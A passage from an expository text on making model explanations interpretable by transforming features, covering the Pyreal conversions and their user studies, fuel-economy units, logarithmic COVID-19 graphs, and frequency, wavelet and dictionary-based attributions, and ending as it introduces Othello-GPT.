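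Combining features can make them easier or harder to understand. The social workers had more than 400 features to deal with, and a total count of past referrals could have replaced several of them. But doctors predicting complications after heart surgery found averages harder to interpret than the original signals. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only one had measured how interpretable the features were by testing people. Its 35 participants received a formula and had to compute the feature's value on new data.

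### Converting the contributions

Pyreal first runs an explanation method and then converts its output. For contributions that add up to a difference in predictions, such as Shapley values, some conversions are easy. The income of 1.23 is a standardised value,

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the average income and $s$ its typical spread. Pyreal recovers the dollars from $x = m + sz$ and leaves the contribution alone. This is correct, because standardising changes each feature separately and invertibly.

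For a one-hot encoded category, Pyreal adds up the contributions of the columns. If the near-bay column contributes $12,000 and the inland column another $5,000 for being false, Pyreal shows a single bar of $17,000 for "near bay". The bars still add up to the right total, but the combined bar is generally not the Shapley value of the category, as Amoukou and colleagues showed. For example, a model might add $60,000 only when the near-bay column is true, the inland column is false and the houses are large. If a block of large houses near the bay is compared with a block of small houses inland, none of the three changes has any effect without the other two, so each gets $20,000. Adding the two location columns gives $40,000 for location and $20,000 for size. If location is treated as one feature from the start, location and size get $30,000 each.

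The neighbourhood's contribution in the house-price example is a similar sum. The model takes in latitude and longitude, and the conversion adds their contributions and labels the result "San Bruno". The total is again right, but the model never received the neighbourhood, and the contribution from location can differ between two blocks in San Bruno. An agent would be wrong to conclude that the model assigns a fixed value to being in San Bruno.

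(To show how tedious this is without Pyreal, Zytek and colleagues print the equivalent code. It deletes the one-hot columns just before trying to add them up, which rather supports their view that writing conversions by hand invites mistakes.)

If the model doesn't use a feature, that feature gets a contribution of zero. If the model uses age ranges, Pyreal shows the person's actual age with the contribution of the range. Showing the actual age doesn't change the function being explained, unlike rounding the ages in the study by Hwang and colleagues, because the model already treats all ages in a range the same.

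Some conversions don't exist. If a model used the courier's area, Pyreal couldn't divide the contribution of 700 between length and width without going back to the classifier. Explanations made of example inputs have the same limit, since an area doesn't determine a length. If a conversion is missing, Pyreal skips that step when the later steps don't need it, and otherwise stops there. Zytek and colleagues leave it to future work to check formally whether converted explanations stay faithful.

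### What 94 people thought of the explanations

Zytek and colleagues recruited 94 people online to find out whether readers like the converted explanations. Thirty had worked in property. All the participants rated their own experience with data science, statistics or machine learning from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as high.

The explanations were SHAP contributions for two models, one predicting Californian house prices and the other predicting whether a student would pass a Portuguese course. Each participant saw five graphs for each model. One model's graphs used the interpretable features and the other's used the model's own features, so nobody saw the same graph in both versions. Participants rated the usefulness of each graph from 1 to 5 and wrote what made it more or less useful.

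| Participants | Number | Interpretable features | Model's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data experience, no property experience | 28 | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data experience, no property experience | 36 | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Property professionals (house prices only) | 30 | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Pyreal is meant for the first group, which also had the clearest preference. Even so, this group rated the interpretable features only about the middle of the scale on average. The people with more data experience leaned the other way. The comparison for the professionals is weak because it uses only the house-price graphs, and each professional saw those in only one version. The two averages therefore come from different people, and at most 11 of the 30 saw the interpretable features.

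A second study casts doubt on the more experienced readers' preference. Twenty new participants saw both versions side by side and picked the more useful one. The twelve with little experience chose the interpretable version in 110 of 120 pairs (92%), and the eight with more experience chose it in 61 of 80 (76%). The difference of 0.28 in the first study may have been chance, or experienced readers may not mind standardised values until they see the alternative.

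In their written comments, 23 participants with little data experience criticised the graphs that used the model's own features, and 21 of them had trouble with the features or their values. One asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Only nine reported any confusion about the features in the interpretable version.

Readable values also exposed a misunderstanding. Some property professionals assumed the graphs described single homes, although the instructions said they described blocks, and one wondered how there could be 190 bedrooms. With a standardised value, that person would have had no reason to question the property's size.

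None of these results measures comprehension. Nobody had to predict what the model would do with a different block or say which feature mattered most, and a graph can seem useful to someone who misreads it. The closest evidence of understanding is that people questioned the model's logic in seven comments on the interpretable graphs, for example by objecting that income had too much influence on the price, but in only one comment on the other graphs. Zytek and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversion worked, since the model was the same in both versions. That seems plausible, but people can also disagree with a model they have misunderstood.

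The study also changed several things at once, including names, units and the number of bars. None of these changes straightened a curve, and we can't tell which of them readers liked.

### Fuel use

Americans measure a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon. A car that does $m$ miles per gallon uses $10{,}000/m$ gallons to drive 10,000 miles. As a function of $m$, this is a curve that is steep for inefficient cars and nearly flat for efficient ones. The same fuel use becomes the straight line $100z$ in the new feature $z = 100/m$, gallons per 100 miles. The map from $m$ to $z$ is invertible for any real car, so the new unit loses no information.

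In 2008, researchers at Duke University published three experiments on whether the unit matters to people. In the first, 77 students ranked five car replacements by how much fuel each would save over 10,000 miles.

| Change (miles per gallon) | Gain | Gallons saved | Correct rank | Average rank given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 to 50 | 16 | 94 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 18 to 28 | 10 | 198 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 42 to 48 | 6 | 30 | 5 | 3.29 |
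| 16 to 20 | 4 | 125 | 2 | 3.73 |
| 22 to 24 | 2 | 38 | 4 | 4.86 |

The average ranks exactly match the order of the gains in miles per gallon. Sixty per cent of the students used that order and 1% used the correct one. In the second experiment, the amount that most of the 74 students were willing to pay also rose linearly with miles per gallon, so they undervalued moderate improvements to a 15-mile-per-gallon car and overvalued a jump to 55.

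The third experiment tested whether people choose better when they also see fuel use in gallons per 100 miles. A town has 100 vehicles that get 15 miles per gallon and 100 that get 34, and it can upgrade either the first group to 19 or the second to 44. All the vehicles drive the same distance, so upgrading the first group saves about twice as much fuel. Of the participants who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose to upgrade the first group, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles. In gallons per 100 miles, the choice only requires comparing two subtractions, 6.67 − 5.26 = 1.41 and 2.94 − 2.27 = 0.67, yet more than a third still chose wrong. They may have relied on the miles per gallon figures, which they could still see.

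Gallons per mile is also easier to average. Suppose one car does 11 miles per gallon in the city and 24 on the motorway, and another does 14 and 19. The first has the higher average, 17.5 against 16.5, but over equal distances on both kinds of road it uses more fuel, 6.6 gallons per 100 miles against 6.2. In experiments with such pairs, people chose the less efficient car about 70% of the time, and using gallons per mile reduced the error.

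Miles per gallon is the better unit for working out how far a car can go on a full tank. That distance is the size of the tank times $m$, so it is a straight line when plotted against miles per gallon and a curve when plotted against gallons per 100 miles.

### Growth curves

On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. A quantity that doubles every day therefore plots as a straight line. During the Covid-19 pandemic, newspapers printed many such graphs, and researchers tested how well people read them.

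Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours*, showed 95 Lithuanian students invented daily case numbers for three countries. The table gives the share of correct answers. A forecast of deaths counted as correct if it fell within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast.

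| Question | Study | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which of two six-day periods did deaths rise more? | Romano and colleagues | 84% | 41% |
| A similar question about an invented infection | Romano and colleagues | 92% | 10% |
| How many deaths will there be a week from now? | Romano and colleagues | 41% | 30% |
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 86% | 42% |
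| When did Spain's daily cases rise more? | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 60% | 96% |

The first question had only two possible answers, so 41% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Most people read the graph as if its scale were linear, which gives the wrong answer on a logarithmic scale. If cases go from 100 to 200 to 400, the second rise is twice the first, but the two look equally tall. If the last number is 350 instead, the second rise is still larger but looks smaller.

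Students made the same mistake on the day 6 question. Spain's point was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which is about 300 on this scale, but many students answered 500. Among those with the logarithmic graph, 62% of computer science students made this mistake, compared with 31% of language students. The science students were more confident in their answers overall, but no more accurate.

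The last question in the table had the opposite result. The Czech outbreak was following the same course as Spain's a little later, while Finland's was smaller. The early Czech curve was still low on the linear scale and looked like Finland's, but its slope on the logarithmic scale showed that it was following Spain's, and people could see this without reading numbers off the axis.

When the students forecast the number of Czech cases, neither scale worked well. The correct answer was 640. With the linear scale, the language students guessed 282 on average and the science students guessed 414. With the logarithmic scale, both groups guessed too high. Misreading the spaces between marks would contribute to this, since it makes numbers look larger than they are.

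The best evidence for logarithmic graphs comes from Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, forecasts from the logarithmic graph were close to correct, and those from the linear graph were much too low. Forecasts from the logarithmic graph were also better at 34%. At 36% to 38%, people underestimated growth on both scales, and the linear graph was clearly worse only when its axis went up to 10,000, which flattened the early curve against the bottom. The axis range did not affect forecasts from the logarithmic graph.

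Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand, which may be one reason why their results differ from those of Romano and colleagues. The two studies also used different curves. The imaginary epidemics were still growing by more than 20% a day at the end, so their logarithmic graphs kept rising steeply. American deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week that participants had to forecast, or about 5% a day. Growth had slowed so much that the logarithmic graph was no longer a straight line that participants could extend.

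A short explanation can help. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students two slides about the graph, added more labels and gridlines, and asked the same questions again. On the day 6 question, science students with the logarithmic graph improved from 35% to 89%, but language students only from 50% to 58%. With the linear graph, correct answers about the future Czech course rose from 61% to 93%. No group tried again without the slides, so some of the improvement may come from a second, more careful look.

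It is less clear whether the scale also changes people's opinions. Romano and colleagues report effects on worry and on support for closing businesses, wearing masks and paying a tax to fund them. But the differences between the two groups were statistically significant only after adjusting for other variables, including whether people had understood the graph. The scale itself affects that understanding, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can create differences that aren't real. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on support for confinement in a survey of 2,500 Canadians.

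### Matching the scale to the question

A straight line helped when its axis measured what the question was about. The fuel question was about gallons, and the new unit counts gallons. The Czech question was about the rate of growth, which is the slope on a logarithmic graph. The questions about increases concerned differences, but the logarithmic scale shows ratios, so straightening the curve hid the answer.

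The courier's area rule has the same trade-off. Its logarithmic form suits a customer who wants to know what happens if both sides grow by 10%. But a customer who asks how much to cut off a 50 by 30 cm parcel needs to hear that it is 10 cm too long, not that it is 0.097 over the limit in logarithms.

None of these experiments tested squared features, so we can only guess whether an engineer could work comfortably with the squares of the drilling errors.

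### Weighted sums against tables and trees

Even a straight boundary in familiar features may not be the easiest rule to use. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared four ways of writing down a classifier. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the class for each. A decision tree tests one condition after another. Propositional rules have the form "if length is over 60 and width is over 20, then oversize". Oblique rules test a weighted sum, as in "if length plus twice the width is over 100, then oversize", so they describe a linear boundary directly.

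*What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of business students who had never used decision tables, trees, propositional rules or oblique rules. The students classified an example, checked whether a statement agreed with the classifier, and decided whether two classifiers were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and found them the easiest to use. Tables also did better than trees and propositional rules, so the arithmetic in the oblique rules can't fully explain the result.

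A table can't always replace a weighted sum, however. The boundary $x_1 + 2x_2 = 100$ slopes, and a table with separate conditions on length and width can only approximate it with steps. A short table would misclassify some parcels near the line, and a more accurate one would need many rows.

The total length of an explanation may matter less than how much of it a reader needs at once. Piltaver and colleagues gave 69 people 98 questions about decision trees of different shapes and sizes. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question, and less on the number of branches or end points. To classify one parcel with a tree, a reader follows a single path and can ignore the rest. With a weighted sum, the reader has to consider every feature with a non-zero weight, because each one can affect the total.

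## Frequencies and wavelets: explaining signals and images in another basis

A weighted sum is easier to use when most of its terms are zero. One second of sound can take 8,000 numbers, and hardly any of them means much alone. Engineers prefer to describe a sound by its frequencies, and an image by edges and textures of various sizes. Each of these patterns combines many samples or pixels, so one term for a pattern can sometimes replace hundreds of small terms.

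### Putting the inverse in front of the network

Suppose a network $f$ takes in a sound as a list of samples $x$, and an invertible transformation $T$ turns the samples into frequencies, $s = T(x)$. Then

$$f(x) = f(T^{-1}(s)).$$

The right-hand side is a function of the frequencies, so any attribution method can divide the score among them. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) call this approach TRIM in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*. The network doesn't need retraining, because $T^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into ordinary samples before the network receives them.

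Take the four samples (1, −1, 1, −1) and a classifier with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1)/4. The score is 1, and each sample contributes ¼. To switch to frequencies, we need four patterns:

$$u_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1), \quad u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 0, -1, 0), \quad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(0, 1, 0, -1), \quad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, 1, -1).$$

The first pattern is a steady level, the next two are a slow wave and the same wave one sample later, and the last is the fastest wave that four samples can hold. Together they form a basis, meaning every signal is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The dot product of each pattern with the signal gives the amount of that pattern in the signal. These amounts are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the patterns' dot products with the classifier's weights are 0, 0, 0 and ½. The fast wave therefore contributes 2 × ½ = 1, and the other three contribute nothing.

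Each contribution is the amount of a pattern in the signal times the classifier's weight on that pattern. A basis gives a short explanation if most of the amounts or most of the weights are zero. The table compares samples and frequencies with a third basis, the Haar wavelets. For four samples, these are (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. All three scores are 1.

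| Signal | Classifier's weights | Samples | Frequencies | Haar wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1)/4 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Click (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | ¼, ½, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ½ |
| Burst (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0)/2 | ½, ½ | ¼, ¼, ½ | 1 |

### What a change of basis can't do

Changing the basis never straightens a curved boundary. If the boundary is linear in the frequencies, say $w \cdot s = c$, and $s = Tx$ for some matrix $T$, then

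$$w \cdot (Tx) = (T^\top w) \cdot x = c,$$

so it was already linear in the samples. Rotating the tilted ellipse had the same limitation. It removed the product term, but the boundary was still an ellipse until we squared the new coordinates.

Squaring works for sounds too. The power of a frequency is the sum of the squares of its coefficients, and for the slow wave it is

$$P = \frac{(x_1 - x_3)^2 + (x_2 - x_4)^2}{2}.$$

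Suppose a classifier detects the slow wave whenever $P$ is at least 1. The boundary is a single threshold in $P$, but in the raw samples it is a quadratic surface, a kind of cylinder. No threshold on a weighted sum of the samples could replace it. The wave (1, 0, −1, 0) and its mirror image (−1, 0, 1, 0) both have a power of 2, so a linear rule would have to detect both, and it would then also detect their average, which is silence.

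Taking the power discards the wave's timing. Squaring the drilling errors merged four holes, but taking the power merges a whole circle of signals, one for every shift of the wave. TRIM has to keep both coefficients of the slow wave because the sound can't be reconstructed from power alone. People usually add the two coefficients' shares to get one number per frequency. Like the sum for latitude and longitude in Pyreal, this gives the right total for the pair. But two sounds with the same power at every frequency can still get different shares if the network responds to timing.

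### Which scales a network uses in maps of matter

Singh and colleagues developed their method for a problem in cosmology. They had 100,000 simulated maps of the matter in the sky, from ten simulated universes, and trained a network to estimate the density of matter from a map. On a test set of 10,000 maps, the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. But a network trained on simulations might rely on numerical artefacts that real maps don't contain, and a heat map of important pixels wouldn't help much to detect this.

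They therefore divided each map into frequency bands, from broad patches to fine grain, and measured each band's contribution with contextual decomposition, a method that tracks how much of every layer's activity comes from chosen features. The contributions peaked around $\ell = 10^4$ (larger $\ell$ means finer detail). Singh and colleagues interpret this range as the most informative because coarser scales vary too much from map to map and the simulation can't resolve finer ones. The peak was also stronger in universes with more matter, which fits what cosmologists know about galaxy clusters, since these are about this size and very sensitive to the density of matter.

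This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out artefacts. One full cycle at $\ell = 10^4$ spans about 2.2 arcminutes, which is less than three of the maps' 0.8-arcminute pixels. A pixel grid can't represent cycles shorter than two pixels, so the most important band is close to the maps' resolution limit.

They also tested the recipe on 500 simulated data sets where the right frequency was known. In each, the class depended on whether the value at one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. They trained a small network on the raw signals and checked whether each attribution method ranked that frequency first. Contextual decomposition failed in 0.4% of cases, DeepLIFT in 3.6%, SHAP in 4.0% and integrated gradients in 4.2%. All four did well, though a class that depends on a single frequency is about the easiest possible case.

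### Voices and heartbeats

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) puts two extra layers in front of a trained network. The first turns samples into frequencies and the second turns them back, so the network's output stays the same. The paper uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network, splitting each neuron's share among its inputs. Stopping between the two added layers gives each frequency's share of the score.

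If LRP has already given sample $n$ the share $R_n$, then one more step gives the share of pattern $k$:

$$R_k = y_k \sum_n u_{k,n}\,\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

Here $y_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the signal, and $u_{k,n}$ is that pattern's value at sample $n$. The total stays the same because summing $y_k u_{k,n}$ over all patterns gives $x_n$.

Vielhaben and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies speakers as male or female from recordings of spoken digits, with 92% accuracy. In one example, the shares of the individual samples were spread fairly evenly over the loud part of the recording, so a reader could learn almost nothing from them. The explanation in frequencies showed a peak between 180 and 200 Hz and further peaks at multiples of that frequency, a pattern typical of female voices.

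The formula can mislead when a signal contains silent samples. If $x_n$ is zero, $R_n is also zero, and the method sets their ratio to zero even if the network is sensitive to that sample. For example, with the click (1, 0, 0, 0) and a classifier with weights (1, −1, 1, −1)/4, explaining $f(T^{-1}(s))$ directly gives the whole score of ¼ to the fast wave, because the classifier responds only to that pattern. The formula gives the fast wave only 1/16, and gives 1/16 to the steady level and 1/8 to the slow wave. The voice recordings were padded with zeros to a fixed length, so they could contain many silent samples.

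Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, apply integrated gradients to $f(T^{-1}(s))$ instead. They extend the method to complex-valued features, as frequency coefficients often are, and it works with any smooth invertible transformation. With frequencies, the straight path from the reference to the input runs through the same signals as before, so the method only redistributes the average gradient. With a non-linear transformation, the path can change, as it did when we squared the features.

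One example is a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. When they deleted the 3% of frequencies that their method ranked highest, the estimate changed by 66.39 beats per minute on average. Deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by only 10.13. Some of this difference must come from the signal itself. A pulse has most of its power in a few frequencies, so deleting 3% of them can erase it, while deleting 3% of its time points leaves it mostly intact. They also deleted random frequencies, which changed the estimate by 8.53, but deleting the strongest frequencies in the signal, regardless of the network, would have been a better comparison.

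The individual explanations are more convincing. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the important frequencies were the heart rate and its double. In another, where it was off by 26.78, they were unrelated to the heart. An engineer could use such explanations to find out when the network is responding to arm movements.

### Wavelets

A frequency pattern extends over the whole signal, so a list of important frequencies doesn't show when anything happened. Vielhaben and colleagues also cut recordings into short windows and explain the frequencies in each, but this requires choosing the windows. Windows with abrupt ends separate neighbouring frequencies well, but a strong frequency can mask a weak one further away in frequency. Windows with soft edges reduce this masking but separate neighbouring frequencies less well.

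Wavelets are short wiggles, like the burst in the table, that come in many sizes and positions. In an image, large wavelets capture outlines and small ones capture fine texture. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute the gradient of a network's score with respect to each wavelet coefficient, or apply integrated gradients to the coefficients. The result shows where the important detail is and how fine it is.

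They tested this on 1,000 photographs with a measure of faithfulness that combines two experiments. One adds the most important features to a blank input and measures how quickly the classifier's score rises, and the other removes them from the full input and measures how quickly it falls. The wavelet method scored 0.370 for faithfulness, and the best pixel-based method, GradCAM, scored 0.061. (The separate results for the two experiments imply 0.398 for the wavelets, which doesn't change the ranking.) On audio, the wavelet method scored at most 0.197, behind ordinary integrated gradients at 0.264.

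The gap for photographs may be partly due to the features themselves. A few large wavelets make a blurry but recognisable picture, whereas the same number of scattered pixels don't. A network could therefore recognise the picture from fewer wavelets than pixels, even if both methods ranked their features equally well.

Wavelets also come in several families. Haar wavelets have sharp jumps and bring out edges, while Daubechies wavelets are smoother and bring out texture. Kasmi and colleagues found that the choice of family made no difference to the results of either experiment on photographs, down to the eighth decimal place. This is surprising, since removing a Haar coefficient changes the image differently from removing a Daubechies coefficient. If faithfulness scores are the same for every family, we can't use them to choose one. The choice still affects the explanation, because a reader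 using Haar wavelets would conclude that the network relies on edges, and a reader using Daubechies wavelets would conclude that it relies on texture.

### Choosing any list of patterns

Frequencies and wavelets come from mathematics, but a doctor might prefer patterns from medicine. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) allow any list of patterns, which they call a dictionary. The dictionary can have far more entries than the signal has samples. Their method, DictXAI, has three steps.

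The first is sparse coding, which looks for a way to build the input from only a few entries. For a dictionary $d_1, \dots, d_K$, it chooses the coefficients $\alpha_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl\|\sum_{j=1}^K \alpha_j d_j - x\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^K |\alpha_j|.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of coefficient magnitude, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero.

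The reconstruction is usually not perfect, and the network might give it a different score. So the second step adds whatever is missing as one more entry,

$$d_0 = x - \sum_{j=1}^K \alpha_j d_j,$$

with a coefficient of 1. The entries now add up to exactly $x$, and the network's score is exactly what it was. Singh and colleagues had already mentioned such leftovers for transformations that aren't perfectly invertible.

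The third step divides the score among the entries. The simplest way is to remove one entry at a time and measure the drop in the score, $R_j = f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP also work.

Suppose the dictionary contains only the fast wave $u_3$, the penalty on coefficients is 0.1, and the signal is again (1, −1, 1, −1), which is $2u_3$. The penalty reduces the coefficient from 2 to 1.9, which leaves a residual $d_0$ of $0.1u_3$. Of the score of 1, the fast wave gets 0.95 and the residual gets 0.05. The residual therefore contains a little of every pattern whose coefficient the penalty reduced, as well as any noise.

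The score would be exact even with a useless dictionary, because everything would end up in the residual, $d_0$. Readers therefore need to know the residual's share of the score. Schnake and colleagues report how well their dictionaries reconstruct images of handwritten digits, but this doesn't measure that share, because a small change to an image can greatly change a network's score.

One dictionary was trained on the digits. Its 800 entries look like pieces of pen strokes, and its mean squared reconstruction error was 0.017. A second has 10,001 entries generated by a formula, nearly all of them small striped patches with a known angle, size and position. Its error was higher, at 0.032, despite having over twelve times as many entries. But its entries come with labels, so an explanation can refer to the angle of a stroke, whereas somebody has to look at the learned entries to decide what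 they represent. A third kind of dictionary contains measurements of pure substances, for explaining measurements of mixtures.

### Removing a watermark

In their first experiment, Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every training image of the digit 6. A network trained on these images can recognise a 6 by its watermark and ignore the digit. They aimed to remove the watermark from the training data by deleting the dictionary entries responsible for it.

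They gave every method the watermark's location. For each method, they ranked its features by how much of their attribution fell in that area and deleted the top ones from the images. They then trained the network on the cleaned images and tested it on images where any digit could have a watermark. The table gives the share of features they had deleted when accuracy peaked, and the gap at that point between DictXAI's accuracy and that of a network trained without watermarks.

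| Watermark | Dictionary entries deleted (DictXAI) | Pixels deleted (LRP) | DictXAI's gap to clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Signature in a corner | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

DictXAI did best on all three watermarks. Deleting frequencies or wavelets distorted the digits, and for the stripe and the dotted line it did no better than leaving the watermark in.

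The dictionary probably explains much of this result. Its 400 entries were learned from the watermarked images, so some of them could represent the watermark with almost none of the digit, while the frequencies and wavelets were fixed in advance. Since every method used the watermark's known location, the experiment mostly measured how cleanly each set of features separates the watermark from the digit, rather than how well the attributions would reveal an unknown watermark.

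The small gaps to clean training are also hard to interpret. The main text describes training new networks, but the supplement describes fine-tuning the old ones on a cleaned version of the watermarked test set. If the final test used the same digits with different watermarks, as the description suggests, the networks had already been trained on those digits. This would help all methods, so the ranking could still be right.

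### Wide heartbeats and mixed microbes

In the second experiment, Schnake and colleagues trained a network to classify the width of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. A wide spike can be a sign of heart disease. The network learned from ten-second recordings and distinguished narrow spikes (at most 85 milliseconds) from wide ones (at least 105) with 95.03% accuracy. LRP on the raw samples mainly highlighted the tall parts of the signal, which doesn't explain how the network tells the two classes apart.

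They then used a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms with known widths and positions, and allowed 150 of them per recording. The explanations suggested that the network mainly responds to wide spikes and predicts "narrow" by default. If so, noise that obscures the spikes should shift its predictions towards "narrow". Adding moderate noise did this, though very strong noise reversed the effect. A shift towards "narrow" would be dangerous for a patient, since a poor recording could make a diseased heart look normal.

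This is the best evidence for the method, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. It isn't conclusive, since random noise also adds many narrow spikes, and the network may have responded to those.

The dictionary's labels give a waveform's width at half its height, but doctors measure a QRS complex from start to finish, which is about twice as long. A doctor who took the labels literally would mistake a 100-millisecond spike for a 50-millisecond one.

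The third experiment used mass spectra, which show the masses of the molecules in a sample. The dictionary contained 48 measurements of each of 23 microbes, and the task was to explain why a similarity score rated two mixtures as alike. With raw spectra, the explanation attributed much of the similarity to microbes that weren't in the mixtures. Once the broad background was filtered out, it attributed nearly all of the similarity to microbes in both mixtures. The explanation thus helped to choose a better way of preparing the data. However, if a microbe is missing from the dictionary, its signal can only be assigned to similar microbes or to the residual.

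### When several codes fit equally well

Every signal has exactly one set of coefficients in a basis, but it can have several in a larger dictionary. Suppose the dictionary contains the four single-sample clicks as well as the four frequency patterns, and the signal is (1, 0, 1, 0). This signal is the sum of two clicks, and also the sum of the steady level $u_0$ and the fast wave $u_3$. Both codes are exact and have two coefficients of 1, so sparse coding ranks them equally.

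The explanations differ, however. For the classifier with weights (1, −1, 1, −1)/4, the score is ½. In the first code, each click contributes ¼. In the second, the fast wave contributes ½ and the steady level contributes nothing. With the same classifier and signal, making the clicks in the dictionary 1% taller would give the first code a lower penalty, so sparse coding would choose it. It would choose the second if we made the frequency patterns 1% taller instead.

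Schnake and colleagues point out that the code is stable if the dictionary is in general position, which roughly means that no entry lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through a few of the others or their negatives. The dictionary of clicks and waves fails this condition, since $u_3$ equals the two clicks minus $u_0$. They also prove that small changes to the input only slightly change the gradient for each entry, but the proof assumes that the network's own gradient changes gradually. The gradient can jump in a ReLU network, like the one they used for the digits.

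The heartbeat dictionary has 60 entries for every sample of the recording, and many of them are nearly identical. A greedy search picked the entries one by one, so its choice between two similar waveforms may be nearly arbitrary. Schnake and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over 200 recordings per class and looking at widths instead of single waveforms. The problem is even milder for the microbes, because it hardly matters which of the 48 measurements of the same microbe is credited.

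*EEG-PRISM* (2026) converts a network's attributions for recordings of brain activity from electrodes to frequencies and to locations in the brain. The conversion to frequencies is invertible, but the conversion to locations isn't, because different patterns of brain activity can produce the same recording at the scalp. The locations therefore partly depend on the assumptions used to choose between those patterns.

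### Is the shortest explanation the best?

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, propose explaining a network in several sets of features and picking the one with the sparsest explanation. But the choice can depend on the measure of sparsity. For a network that classifies electrical devices by their power use, Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out an explanation is, favoured frequencies over time points (3.35 against 3.50, where lower is sparser). Their own measure favoured time points (0.80 against 0.40, where higher is sparser).

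The sparsest explanation can also be trivial. For any linear classifier, we can choose a basis whose first pattern is proportional to the classifier's weights. The explanation of every signal then has a single term, which is the score itself, as with the height of the bowl above the ellipse. The fast wave in the first example is such a pattern, and it makes a good explanation only because people can recognise a fast wave without knowing anything about the classifier.

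In *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021) avoid the trivial answer by allowing only wavelets. They adjust the wavelet's shape until the network's attributions fall on few coefficients. In a simulation where the true wavelet was known, they recovered it almost perfectly from some starting points. However, they chose the settings by comparing the results with the true wavelet, which nobody can do with real data. They also used a learned wavelet to build a simple new model for the maps of matter. Its typical error in the density was 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the network. The new model is easier to read than the network, but because it is also more accurate, it isn't a description of the network.

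The features also determine what counts as absent. Many attribution methods treat zero as "nothing there". Rezaei and Liu note that people often shift power-use data to have an average of zero, which gives a switched-off device a negative value. Explanations of such data highlighted periods when nothing was happening. Shifting the minimum back to zero solved this, but the method has to store the old minimum as an extra feature. That feature tends to get a very large share of the attribution because changing it moves the whole series. Rezaei and Liu therefore leave it out, so the remaining attributions no longer add up to the score.

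Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* that frequencies don't have this problem, because setting a frequency's power to zero removes it completely, whereas a pixel always has some colour. They also found that an image network could classify 80% of photographs correctly from only 4% of the frequency features. That is strikingly little, but their argument about deletion is weaker, because an image is also a sum of single-pixel patterns, and setting one pixel to zero removes one term from that sum just as completely. Removing a term completely also doesn't guarantee that the result looks like an image with something missing. In the watermark experiment, deleting frequencies left visible distortions across the whole digit.

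## Othello-GPT: "black or white" against "mine or yours"

So far, the new features have described a classifier's input, such as a parcel, a hole or a sound. Researchers face a similar choice when they look for a property inside a network, because they have to decide how to describe it. In the best-known example, they first looked for the colour of each disc on a game board, and later for which player owned it. The network and its activations, the numbers it computes internally, stayed the same. Changing the description of the property was enough to make a linear boundary work.

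### A network that never sees the board

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 by 8 board. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if this traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to tell who owns it now.

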